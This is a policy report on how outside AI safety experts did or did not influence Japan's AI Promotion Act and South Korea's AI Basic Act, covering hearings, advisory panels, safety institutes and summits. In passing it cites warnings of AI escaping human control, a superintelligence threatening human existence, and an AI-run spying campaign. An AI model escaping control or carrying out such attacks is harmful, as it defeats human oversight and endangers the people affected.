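# How outside AI safety experts have reached the makers of Japan's AI Promotion Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act

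## What do the two laws require, and what would count as influence on them?

Japan and South Korea each have a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, sometimes translated as the AI Framework Act, on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Both governments presented their laws mainly as ways to make industry more competitive, and both are now revising them.

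Outside safety experts, who work on the safety of AI systems but not for a government or a company that the law would regulate, are among the people with an interest in the result. Some of them worry about accidents and misuse on a very large scale, which was not the main subject of either law. Whether anyone in office listened to them is a separate question from whether that changed any clause, and the answers to both depend on what the laws contain.

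### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's Act has 28 articles, most of which give tasks to the state. The English version on the government's translation site, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), describes AI in Article 1 as fundamental to the country's economy and society. The Act ultimately aims to improve citizens' lives and develop the national economy soundly. Article 3 adds the goals of keeping AI research capacity in Japan and making its AI industries more competitive internationally. It also contains the Act's main passage on harm, which lists crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as problems that misuse of AI may facilitate. To address them, it prescribes transparency in development and use, along with "other necessary measures".

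Weak investment explains much of this emphasis. The Cabinet Office's summary of the Act stressed how little private money went into AI in Japan, according to *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank. Stanford University had ranked Japan 12th in the world for private AI investment. A 2024 white paper had already set the goal of making Japan the world's "most AI-friendly country".

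The Act creates an AI Strategic Headquarters inside the cabinet to run the policy. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member. No scientist, company or civic group has a seat. The only provision for outsiders is Article 25, which allows the Headquarters to ask others to cooperate when it finds this "particularly necessary".

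The Headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan, which turns the Act's general principles into government measures. The prime minister then submits the draft to the cabinet for a decision and publishes the approved plan. Later changes to the plan follow the same process. Article 18, which governs the plan, does not require the government to consult anyone outside it, so the government can choose whether to hear from outside experts.

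The central provision for companies in Japan's Act is Article 7, which covers anyone who develops or provides products or services that use AI, or who uses AI in a business. These firms are to "endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries with AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The Future of Privacy Forum describes this as only a duty to make reasonable efforts, but it worked from a machine translation. The government's English text uses a stronger verb for firms than for citizens, who need only endeavor to cooperate under Article 8.

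Japan's Act contains no penalties, so even its stronger wording is hard to enforce. Article 16 requires the government to collect information on AI trends, analyse cases in which misuse of AI has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and consider countermeasures. Based on the results, the government gives guidance and advice to firms and research institutes, or takes "other necessary measures". The article gives it no power to enter premises, demand documents or order a company to stop. Japanese news outlets reported that the government would probably be able to publish the names of offending firms, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers this a real deterrent in a business culture that values reputation. The Japanese law firm Oh-Ebashi (2025), however, wrote that participants in policy discussions had suggested naming firms but that no formal mechanism for it existed.

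Lawyers call this approach soft law, meaning guidelines that firms follow voluntarily, as opposed to hard law, which is legally binding. The AI Promotion Act legally requires the government to set up the Headquarters and write the plan, but for companies it works mostly as soft law. The practical detail is in the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries published in April 2024.

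Japan's binding laws still apply to AI. The law firm Oh-Ebashi notes that a company may breach the Act on the Protection of Personal Information if it feeds personal data into an AI system for a purpose it never disclosed, and may be liable under consumer law if it publishes a misleading advertisement written by AI. The statutes the firm discusses protect personal data, copyright and consumers, and none of them deals with the dangers that a very capable model might pose in itself.

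Article 2 of the AI Promotion Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to act on the results if it finds this necessary. The article sets no deadline, so the government had a legal basis for revisiting the law whenever it chose. In October 2026, a Cabinet Office working group took up amendments that could introduce penalties.

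### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Korean law is also a promotion law, but it puts direct duties on companies. Its purpose clause lists human rights and dignity and the quality of life before "strengthening national competitiveness", according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). But just before enforcement began, The Korea Herald reported the position of the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which drafts and enforces the detailed rules, that the law was designed primarily to help the domestic AI sector grow, with baseline safeguards alongside.

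South Korea's Act provides for a presidential council on AI strategy and an AI safety institute, and a long chapter commits the state to supporting data centres, training data, start-ups and research. The Act regulates only three areas, and also requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea. Much of the detail is in the enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in what the statute leaves open, and in the ministry guidelines below it.

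The first area is high-impact AI. This means systems that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights, and that operate in a listed field. The list includes energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, public services and the assessment of school pupils. A company must check in advance whether its system belongs in this category, and it can ask the ministry to confirm. If the system does belong, Article 34 requires:

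- a plan for managing risks
- a plan for explaining the system's results, its main criteria and its training data, as far as is technically feasible
- a plan for protecting users
- human oversight of the system
- records that prove the company took these steps

Under Article 35, the company must also "endeavor" to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights. Skipping the assessment carries no fine, but public bodies are to give priority to products that have undergone one.

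The ministry's guidelines largely limit the category to systems that run without human intervention. The Korea Herald reported in January 2026 that officials knew of no domestic service that qualified, though they thought highly autonomous vehicles might later.

The guidelines also affect whom the law protects. In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (2026), Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University who serves on the presidential council, imagines one company that develops a recruitment system, a second that resells it, a third that uses it to choose staff, and a job applicant. On the ministry's reading, the first two companies have duties, and the "user" they must protect is the hiring company. The applicant gets direct protection only through the impact assessment, although some of the ministry's guidance recommends considering people like her as well. Park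 has argued since 2021 against following the European Union's model, so he has taken a side in the dispute, but his reading of the definitions rests on published guidelines that anyone can check.

The second area is high-performance AI, which is closest to the concerns of most safety experts. Article 32 applies to systems trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations (their training compute), a threshold set by the decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety accidents, and report the results to the minister.

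The third area is transparency. Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, and must mark generated output as AI-generated. Where artificial sound, images or video are hard to tell from the real thing, users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made them. For other generated content, an invisible label in the file's metadata is enough. These duties fall on businesses, and Park points out that this leaves out the private individuals who make most deepfakes.

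South Korea's act caps fines at 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Accounts differ on what triggers a Korean fine. The Korea Herald, reporting a ministry briefing, wrote that a company is fined only if it ignores a corrective order. Two article-by-article summaries, Kang's and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, list two further grounds: failing to give users the required notice, and failing to appoint a representative in Korea. The law firm Cooley adds refusing an inspection. The two summaries are the better guide because they follow the text of the statute. None of these accounts lists neglecting the duties for high-impact or high-performance AI as a ground in itself, so a company that neglects them risks a fine only if it then disobeys a ministry order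 to comply.

Even those fines are on hold. When the Ministry of Science and ICT published its draft decree in November 2025, it promised a grace period of at least one year before imposing any, and it may extend that period. Until the period ends, the ministry will also refrain from investigations except, as Park notes, in serious cases such as loss of life or human rights abuses. The grace period is the ministry's own enforcement policy and lasts until January 2027 at the earliest, so in October 2026 neither country is routinely fining anyone under its AI law.

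The Assembly passed an amendment to the Korean law on 30 December 2025, before the original was in force, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a law firm's note on a later draft of the decree. Part of the amendment took effect on 22 January 2026, and the rest was due to follow on 21 July. The measures in the note include support for AI specialists and wider use of AI in the public sector.

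| | Japan: AI Promotion Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 May 2025 | 26 December 2024 |
| In force | Mostly from 4 June 2025 | 22 January 2026 |
| Stated purpose | Better lives and a sound national economy | Rights and dignity, quality of life, national competitiveness |
| Duties on firms | Cooperate with government measures | Duties for high-impact AI, high-performance AI and generated content |
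| State powers over firms | Guidance and advice | Investigations and corrective orders |
| Penalties | None | Fines up to 30 million won, after a grace period of at least one year |
| Where the detail sits | AI Basic Plan and voluntary guidelines | Enforcement decree and ministry guidelines |

### Catastrophic risk and the other harms

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from AI. The usual examples are help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over a system. Most of the debate in both countries has been about rights and consumer harms, such as a bank's software rejecting a borrower for a bad reason, a fake video humiliating a schoolgirl, a chatbot leaking a customer's address, or a model learning from an illustrator's work without permission. These harms can be grave and affect many people, but they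 usually reach identifiable victims one at a time, and courts and regulators have some means of remedying them afterwards.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of harm call for different rules. A law can protect the borrower by regulating how banks use AI, whatever model they buy. Such a law does little to stop someone from using a powerful general model to design a weapon, because that person will not register as a provider of high-impact AI. Rules for catastrophic risk therefore tend to apply to the model's developer, before anything has gone wrong. Japan's Article 16 fits this purpose poorly because it tells the government to analyse cases in which someone's rights have already been harmed, although the broader instruction to study AI trends leaves room for other analysis.

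Korea's list of high-impact fields includes power supply and nuclear facilities, where a failure could be disastrous. But the duties in those fields cover only AI that an operator has chosen to install, not an outside attacker's AI. Article 32 of the Korean act is the closest either law comes to a rule on catastrophic risk, because it applies based on a model's scale rather than its field of use. Still, it refers only to "risks" and "safety accidents", so a company could satisfy much of it by addressing more ordinary failures.

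A stricter AI law is therefore not always a win for people worried about catastrophe. If Korea required more visible labels on AI-generated images, digital-rights groups (civic bodies concerned mainly with privacy, discrimination, labour and human rights) might fairly claim progress, but the risk of losing control of an AI system would not change.

### How to tell influence from attendance

Experts, officials and journalists all have reasons to overstate an expert's influence. Experts want to show results, and ministry officials want to show that they consulted widely. Four questions help correct for this.

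First, the expert must have made a demand before the decision, and it must be specific enough for a reader to tell whether the government met it. A general warning that AI may be dangerous fits almost any later safety rule, so it is weak evidence of having caused one.

The next question is whether the demand had a channel to the people drafting the text. That channel could be a seat on a panel, a parliamentary hearing, a private meeting or a public comment period, like the one the Korean ministry held on its draft decree from 12 November to 22 December 2025.

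To count as influence, the text must also have changed afterwards in the direction the expert demanded. The text includes guidelines and plans as well as the statute. The Korean ministry's guidelines changed who counts as a user of AI without altering the Act, and Japan's Basic Plan could take up a new risk while the law stayed the same. The best evidence is a pair of drafts, one from before the expert spoke and one from after.

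The last question is whether something else could explain the change. The ministry may have planned it all along. Other groups may have wanted the same thing, a foreign law may have served as the model, or a scandal may have forced the minister to act. Most claims of influence fail this test, or at least remain unproven.

Suppose a ministry appoints a panel of forty people to revise its guideline on large AI models, and one of them is a university researcher. She submits a paper asking that developers report serious safety incidents within three days. Eight months later the ministry publishes the revised guideline, which adds a duty to report serious incidents within fifteen days, and a newspaper credits her with the change.

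But the ministry's first draft, written before the panel met, may already have contained the reporting duty. A foreign law that the officials were using as a model may have the same fifteen-day limit. Or the companies on the panel may have pressed for fifteen days against her three, in which case she lost on the point she cared about. Her seat and her paper would be the same in each case, so an observer can't use them to tell which one happened. If the first draft had no reporting duty, nobody else asked for one, and the minutes show an official taking up her proposal, then she has a good claim to the duty, though not to the deadline.

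One Korean case comes close to that standard. Early versions of the bill declared that the state would allow AI first and regulate it later. Park recounts that civic groups attacked this clause in March 2023, that the National Human Rights Commission recommended deleting it that August, and that the Assembly dropped it when it reviewed the bill again after the 2024 election. The demand was precise, the channel is on record and the text changed as requested. Park also writes that the ministry had been trying to keep the clause, so officials probably would not have removed it without pressure. This looks like influence by digital-rights groups and a human rights body in a dispute over rights, and it is not evidence that anyone listened to experts on catastrophic risk.

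The test can miss influence that happens in private conversation. An official may take an idea from a dinner or a phone call and never write down where it came from. In such cases, the public record cannot show whether an expert changed the text.

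## Who are the outside safety experts, and how do they reach officials informally?

The best-documented group of outside safety experts in Japan is the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit that supports research and builds a community of researchers and practitioners. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. ALIGN's chair, Koichi Takahashi, is a professor at Keio University and leads a laboratory at RIKEN, a national research institute.

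Takahashi argued in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* (2024) that the Japanese debate had dealt mainly with immediate harms such as bias, privacy and copyright, and had paid little attention to risks from more capable future systems. His examples were biological and cyber attacks, AI that nobody can control, autonomous weapons and state surveillance. Catastrophic risk is therefore central to ALIGN's work.

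ALIGN's goal for the following eighteen months was to make AI safety "a normal part of public discussion, research, and policy consideration in Japan". Takahashi made no specific demands and did not name a clause, a ministry or a duty for companies.

ALIGN may have made more specific requests elsewhere, but searches in English and Japanese found no submission from it to the government. One could easily go unnoticed in a public comment round. When the Cabinet Office consulted on the revised AI Basic Plan from 19 to 23 June 2026, it received 8,774 comments, 153 of them from organisations, according to its *「人工知能基本計画（素案）」に対する意見募集結果概要* (2026). The overview summarises the main opinions without naming the senders, and officials edited some comments before publishing them. An organisation can still make its views public by posting its own comments, as the Japan Association of New Economy, an industry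 body, did in *Submitted Comments on the "AI Basic Plan (Draft)"* (2026). The association also complained that less than a week was too short a time to comment.

ALIGN is small and relies on volunteers. Takahashi counted about 100 active members in its online workspace in June 2024. A year later, *AIアライメントの新たな地平* ("new horizons for AI alignment"), by ALIGN director Hayashi (2025), put the community at more than 290, though that figure may include less active members. ALIGN's outside advisers include Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in the United States and David Dalrymple of ARIA, a British research funding agency. Neither Takahashi nor Hayashi gave ALIGN's budget or number of paid staff.

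Some of ALIGN's leaders also work in industry. Its co-founder Ryota Kanai runs Araya, an AI and neuroscience company. Under Japan's Act, Araya is expected to cooperate with the government, as is every business that develops or uses AI. On a strict definition, Kanai is therefore not an outsider, although ALIGN itself has no product to protect.

Less is on record about AI Safety Tokyo, a study group. An English search found no policy submission from it.

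### Why catastrophic risk had few advocates in Japan

One explanation is cultural. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, argues that Japanese people worry less than Westerners about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. On this account, Shinto and Buddhism draw no sharp line between people and machines, and popular culture presents robots as friends. Ichikawa also counted sentences in government AI strategies and found that 2.5 per cent of those in Japan's 2022 strategy dealt with governance, compared with 65 per cent in a 2020 European Union white paper.

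The count only weakly supports the cultural argument. The European document was largely about how to regulate AI, while Japan's was a plan for using it, so one would expect a gap whatever the two publics believed. Also, officials wrote both texts, and their choice of topics is poor evidence of what ordinary people fear.

Hayashi's explanation has more to do with industry. He told an audience in June 2025 that only the companies and governments trying to build AGI take alignment seriously, and that Japan is not even competing to build it. In his view, Japan concentrates instead on its domestic rules and on collecting information from the United States. He did not test this observation, but it would explain why researchers who study loss of control found few officials with a practical reason to listen.

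At least one senior politician now talks about these dangers in the same terms as ALIGN. Masaaki Taira, a lawmaker in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and a former digital minister, told an international conference that biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that evolve on their own and the loss of human control threaten every country. The Boston Global Forum reported that he wanted international rules modelled on those for nuclear weapons, with China taking part. The Forum did not say where he got these ideas, which may have come from safety researchers, companies or foreign governments.

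Some of Japan's university scholars of AI governance can reach officials more easily because they used to be officials themselves. Hiroki Habuka, a research professor at Kyoto University's law school, was previously deputy director for global digital governance at the economy ministry, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). He also holds a post at CSIS, an American think tank. A former official knows which division drafts a guideline and whom to call about it. But Habuka's reports cover Japanese AI policy as a whole, so we can't infer from his access how much officials hear about catastrophic risks.

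### Who speaks about catastrophic risk in South Korea?

It is unclear whether Korean university safety researchers, or any Korean group campaigning for alignment or a pause in AI development, made demands of the government. But warnings about catastrophe did reach policy readers. 유, 노 and colleagues, at South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute, wrote that even AI experts in universities and industry warn of a superintelligence that could grow by itself, escape control and threaten human existence. They included this as background to their report on new AI safety institutes abroad and South Korea's plan for its own. They were summarizing other people's warnings, which is different from demanding a particular rule.

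Regional bodies offer governments help more often than they ask for specific rules. AI Safety Asia (2026), writing in March after the India AI Impact Summit, describes its work as bringing policymakers, experts and civic groups together so that they have the knowledge and contacts to govern advanced technology. Such work could shape how an official thinks about a problem years later, but we found no meetings between the organisation and Japanese or Korean officials, and no request from it to change either law.

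### How digital-rights groups and company researchers differ

Korean digital-rights groups have published much more specific demands. Byoung-il Oh, president of the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, set out his objections to the AI Basic Act in an article for APC, an international network of civic groups. He criticised the Act because it:

- prohibits no uses of AI outright
- covers too few providers of high-impact AI and punishes violations too lightly
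- defines the people whom AI affects but gives them no rights or remedies
- places no duties on providers of general-purpose AI, such as disclosing their training data
- exempts AI for defence and national security

Oh's examples concern daily life. He asks how a job applicant could discover that recruitment software is biased, whether police cameras that predict crime will watch ordinary citizens, and how much personal information digital textbooks collect from pupils. Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights also published a longer report on these subjects with APC's support. Oh does not mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control over AI in the article.

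Still, digital-rights groups and safety experts have reasons to support some of the same rules. Both could favour duties on the developers of general-purpose models, because these models are used in many fields. Oh's objection to the defence exemption also fits Takahashi's worries about autonomous weapons and state surveillance. But the two groups would probably want different things from developers. Publishing training data helps a regulator look for bias and an illustrator find her drawings, but it does not test whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. A safety expert would want that test done before release, though it would do little for a job applicant.

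Company researchers are closer to the safety experts in subject matter, and some have excellent access to officials. On 11 May 2026, executives from Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, met South Korea's vice science minister Ryu Je-myung and officials from the country's AI Safety Institute. CyberMaterial (2026), a secondary source, lists the topics as AI safety cooperation, cybersecurity partnerships and domestic AI policy. Anthropic can offer officials knowledge of its unreleased models, which an academic usually cannot, but it also has a commercial interest in the policy it discussed alongside safety cooperation. If a ministry hears about extreme risks only from developers, it has no independent expert to tell it which of their claims to doubt.

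### Hearings in Japan's ruling party

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) is the most visible informal route in Japan. Its committee on AI invites speakers, and the party then publishes recommendations addressed to named ministries. An annex to its second-generation AI white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), lists 26 agenda items between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026 with the speakers for each, an unusually complete record for an informal channel.

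Companies appear in at least 15 of the 26 items. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke on 29 October 2025 about his company's origins, vision of responsible AI and plans to sell products in Japan. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke on 17 March 2026 about the arrival of AGI and what it could mean for Japan. Other sessions covered robots, defence, schools, stablecoins and help for small businesses. No item lists a speaker from an outside safety organisation, and none has loss of control or mass-casualty weapons as its stated subject.

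The party did hear from ALIGN's chair, Takahashi, on 16 April 2026, but it listed him as a Keio professor, and the session was about data centres for AI agents. The other speakers came from an NTT data centre company and two ministries. Takahashi may still have raised safety, but the annex has no minutes. The hearing shows that the party knows him, but not whether it has ever asked him about the risks that ALIGN studies.

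The hearings do give the party information and language. The white paper's opening pages quote Legg's warning that society has seen only the prologue to an enormous change. Its chapter on trust cites Anthropic's disclosures about a 2025 spying campaign in which AI carried out most of the attack, and about a 2026 model called Mythos that found large numbers of unknown software flaws. The party then recommends that the government regularly collect the safety documents that AI developers publish. Companies can therefore inform the party through their publications as well as in person.

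One recommendation comes close to what safety experts want. The party asked the communications ministry to lead international talks on auditing especially powerful models and on containing a model that becomes a threat. The white paper does not credit the idea to anyone. Legg or Amodei may have suggested it, a lawmaker may have thought of it, or the party may have borrowed it from debates abroad. Taira, whose website carries the white paper, already held similar views. Under the test for influence, the recommendation matches a concern about catastrophic risk, but nobody can trace it to a request from an outside expert.

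The party also used the hearings to discuss Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), the state body that evaluates AI systems. The sequence of events is a warning against reading too much into a date:

- On 26 November 2025, J-AISI's head, Akiko Murakami, spoke to the party about strengthening the institute. The Cabinet Office spoke at the same session about safety institutes in Japan and abroad.
- On 12 December, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025) reported that a draft government plan would double the institute's staff.
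- On 17 December, the party took up a draft of its own urgent proposal to strengthen the institute.

The party's written proposal came too late to have prompted the government's plan, although lawmakers could have pressed for the plan privately beforehand. The Cabinet Office may equally have wanted more staff from the start and used the November session to win the party's support. Either way, the main witness was not an outsider, since Murakami was speaking for a state body about its own resources.

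Party work can also produce a draft bill. In February 2024 an LDP project team presented the outline of a bill that would have required developers of advanced AI to notify and report to the government. The party's 2026 white paper attributes the ideas to volunteers from its working group. Ichikawa thinks the motive was less to reduce risk in Japan than to avoid criticism if advanced AI caused trouble elsewhere and Japan had no law. If so, a safety-minded clause could appear in a draft even if safety experts had not persuaded anyone that the danger was serious.

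A place in the working group is therefore more valuable than a single hearing, because its members can help to write the text. The seven members in 2026 were:

- a former head official of the Digital Agency
- a professor at Hitotsubashi University
- a researcher at the Institute of Geoeconomics, a think tank
- three lawyers from large commercial firms
- a lawyer who runs the AI company AVILEN

None of the working group's members represents an AI safety organisation. The party lists their employers but not the law firms' clients, and it has not published who drafted which passage. For example, the white paper includes a call for the government to consider penalties for firms that defy requests under Japan's Act, but it does not show whether the working group or the lawmakers proposed this.

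### Lawmakers' forums in Seoul

In South Korea, civic groups use public events at the National Assembly to put arguments to lawmakers. Oh's article includes undated photographs of a discussion there on how to implement the AI Basic Act and of a press conference outside the building. The captions do not name the lawmakers or officials present. A Korean-language search found no lawmakers' forum on catastrophic risk.

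Open Net Korea (2025), a digital-rights group, posted an agenda for a conference on 15 September 2025 that included a 50-minute roundtable with a South Korean government official on the country's leadership in AI policy. The official's name was still to be announced, and the moderator was still to be confirmed. The organisers clearly wanted to talk with the government, but the agenda can't show whether the roundtable took place, who attended or what the official took away from it.

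Forums like these give a group a public platform and a chance to meet a lawmaker's staff. Their main weakness as evidence is that the useful exchange often happens in private afterwards, when an aide asks for a one-page proposal.

### The two AI safety institutes

Each country's safety institute gives outside researchers a technical contact inside the state. An institute may be unable to write binding rules, but it can produce tests and definitions that ministries later adopt.

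In July 2025, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) listed three roles for itself: supporting the government, serving as the hub of AI safety in Japan, and collaborating with organisations that work on AI safety. A year later, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) kept the first two and replaced the third with building international consensus. Its hub role still includes collecting new work from industry and universities. The change does not by itself show that outside organisations lost access, because the institute may only have simplified the slide.

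The institute has also had close links with business. According to Japan SPOTLIGHT (2024), Murakami was both head of J-AISI and chief digital officer of the insurer Sompo Japan when she took part in a magazine roundtable in April 2024. The other panellists were Yutaka Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, and an economy ministry official. Matsuo later spoke to the LDP about national AI strategy, on 25 February 2026, so the same few experts can appear in the press, on official bodies and before the ruling party.

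J-AISI reaches a wider group through events. On 15 and 16 January 2026 it hosted the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI with the Cabinet Office. NICT's *Report on Participation in the Hiroshima Global Forum for Trustworthy AI* (2026) mentions companies, international organisations and other participants from Japan and abroad. The report describes a talk by Yuko Harayama, who heads an expert centre hosted by NICT, a state research institute. Officials also attend events that others organise. Takahiro Sumitomo, a Cabinet Office counsellor, opened an AI governance event described in a later University of Tokyo report (2026), but companies gave most of the short talks. A safety researcher could have spoken informally with the right official at either event without the published accounts mentioning it.

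The clearest case of an outside body working with South Korea's safety institute is that of an American think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) reports that the two began discussing the Korean institute's AI Risk Map in July 2025. The map sorts risks by their causes, the stage at which they arise and who is responsible, so that the government and companies can plan standards and oversight. In November a Korean delegation visited Washington, presented its progress and proposed joint work on risks to national security.

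This partnership is partly about catastrophic risk. IST mentions growing concern about declining human control over autonomous systems, and its staff work with national security specialists. IST names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as a funder but does not give an amount. Minnseok Choi, the Korean institute's assistant director, praised IST's expertise and said it would help build a more systematic map.

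It is harder to tell what IST changed in the map. Its article doesn't include an earlier draft, list IST's suggestions or give an example of one that the Korean team accepted. IST's trust officer called the partnership an opportunity to see its work put into practice by an allied government, which is a hope about the future. The map is a reference for policymakers and companies, and IST does not claim to have changed the AI Basic Act or its enforcement decree. IST appears to have a working relationship with the institute and may have influenced a technical document.

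### International reports and summits

International meetings have affected institutions more clearly than the text of the two laws. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and Britain and the United States set up safety institutes. Ichikawa notes that Japan announced one the following month. South Korea co-hosted the next summit in Seoul in May 2024, and 유 and colleagues write that the government used the summit to make its plan for a safety institute official.

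The summits probably hastened both decisions, given the timing. The timing is weaker evidence that independent experts had influence, because Japan and South Korea also had diplomatic reasons to match their allies. Ichikawa sees Japan's speed as a sign that it wanted a say in international standards. Safety researchers may have helped put the subject on the British government's agenda. If so, they reached Japanese officials indirectly, through that government.

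The International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on advanced AI, works in a similar way. Governments nominate experts to advise on it, and these nominees learn the findings early and have regular contact with foreign scientists. If a nominee later briefs a minister at home, the briefing will not appear in the published report.

On 15 May 2026 the British Embassy in Seoul hosted a public discussion of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which it organised with Britain's AI Security Institute and the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a state think tank. According to KDI's *‘2026 International AI Safety Report’ Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026), Korean and foreign specialists discussed the report's findings and what they meant for policy. The event came too late to affect the AI Basic Act or its original decree, but the ministry was still working on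 the details of the Act, and later guidelines and amendments could still draw on it.

Smaller meetings can bring outsiders and officials together without a negotiation. "Track 1.5" dialogues are designed for officials to talk with academics and business people. APF Canada's *Canada-Republic of Korea Track 1.5 Dialogue* describes one on AI in Seoul on 9 July 2025, which the foundation organised with a Korean policy institute and the Canadian embassy. People can speak more freely at such a meeting because nobody has to defend an official position, but this also makes it hard to prove that a particular argument changed someone's mind.

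Safety organisations also run their own events alongside the large summits. On 20 February 2026, AI Safety Connect held a session in New Delhi on how governments could coordinate on AI safety. Its speakers included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist representing the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), the group meets twice a year, at the AI summits and the UN General Assembly, so a diplomat who misses one session can attend the next. No record turned up of a Japanese or Korean official attending the New Delhi session.

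### Public appeals

People without a contact in a ministry can make their case in print. In *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* (7 August 2026), Henry Haggard and McKinney, two former American diplomats at the AI Diplomatic Engagement Network (ADEN), urge safety researchers to pay more attention to the officials drafting rules in Seoul and planning policy in Tokyo. They argue that both countries are settling how to report incidents, test models in their own languages and staff their safety institutes, and that these choices will be hard to reverse. Haggard once headed political affairs at the US embassy in Seoul, so he may know some of the officials he hopes to reach. The article does not mention a meeting with any of them.

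Haggard and McKinney advise researchers to present safety as something that makes Korean and Japanese AI trustworthy enough to export. They argue that a proposal that looks like a foreign restriction will struggle with governments whose national strategies depend on building their own AI. This is sensible advice for getting officials to listen, given how both governments justified their laws. But it works better for tests that reassure foreign buyers than for a rule that delays a domestic model because it might help someone make a weapon. Such a delay costs money now and may never bring in a customer.

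The advice also makes influence harder to trace. If a researcher worried about loss of control asks for better model testing on the grounds that it would help exports, and a ministry agrees, the official record will probably mention only exports. An open letter makes its signatories' aims public, but readers can't tell whether it reached the person writing the rules unless an official cites it or a draft changes to match it.

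## Who was heard when Japan wrote its 2025 law?

Two advisory panels did the preparatory work for Japan's AI Promotion Act. Neither had a member from an independent AI safety organisation or invited one to speak. The panels heard 15 guests and received 4,557 public comments. The clearest request for rules on losing control of AI came from a trade association for electronics companies, which otherwise supported starting from existing laws.

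### The two panels

The older panel, the AI Strategy Council, began in May 2023 and published a provisional list of AI policy issues on 26 May. It sat below a body of cabinet ministers chaired by the chief cabinet secretary. In July 2024 the government created the AI Institutional Study Group beneath the Council and asked it how Japan should govern AI, including whether the country needed a new law. The study group first met on 2 August 2024, jointly with the Council. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chaired both panels.

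The Cabinet Office listed the panels' members and the guests at the study group's hearings in the panels' interim report of 4 February 2025. The table sorts them by main post and field. Matsuo sat on both panels, so together they had 21 different members.

| | AI Strategy Council | Study group | Hearing guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and industry bodies | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Law | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Computer science | 2 | 1 | 0 |
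| Social science and policy | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Civil society | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| State AI safety institute | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent safety research | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local government, research and standards bodies | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 14 | 15 |

Two members of the study group worked on safety, though not as outsiders. Akiko Murakami, the deputy chair, ran the state's safety institute, J-AISI. Yuko Harayama headed the Tokyo expert centre of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. Her centre supported projects on testing generative AI for safety. Both could have told the others how such tests work. The only civil society member, Yuka Kakinuma, came from an association of consumer advisers.

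The study group held its three hearings on 23 August, 10 September and 12 September 2024. At the last one, it heard from Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm, Meta, the telecoms company NTT, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and one professor. Earlier guests included the education company Benesse, the delivery firm Yamato, two Japanese AI developers, two legal experts and the city of Kobe. All three hearings were about the risks of AI and how rules should respond to them, so a guest could have raised catastrophic risk. The interim report does not attribute any such warning to a named guest or member.

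ALIGN, the safety network described earlier, was close to this process through its chair, Koichi Takahashi. A communications ministry list of 6 December 2024 names him as a member of the ministry's own advisory council on AI and gives his ALIGN position alongside his academic posts. The council's chair, Osamu Sudo, was the professor at the 12 September hearing, and its deputy chair, Susumu Hirano, sat on the study group. Both helped prepare the law, and either could have passed on Takahashi's concerns. But the interim report does not mention ALIGN, and serving on the same council is weak evidence that either did.

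After the September hearings, the study group held no formal meeting until 26 December, when it considered a complete draft of the report. Both panels discussed the draft at the prime minister's office the same day, in a meeting that lasted half an hour, according to their minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024). The most important drafting probably happened in the autumn, between meetings, when officials decided what to take from the hearings.

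### Why the panels preferred existing laws and voluntary measures

The panels thought that Japan used too little AI and that strict rules could make this worse. Their interim report cited government figures showing that 9.1 per cent of people in Japan used generative AI, against 46.3 per cent in the United States and 56.3 per cent in China. Among companies, the share was 46.8 per cent in Japan and 84.7 per cent in the United States. The panels warned that Japan would become less competitive if the gap persisted. They also wanted the state to pay for computing facilities, Japanese-language data and training for AI specialists, who were in short supply.

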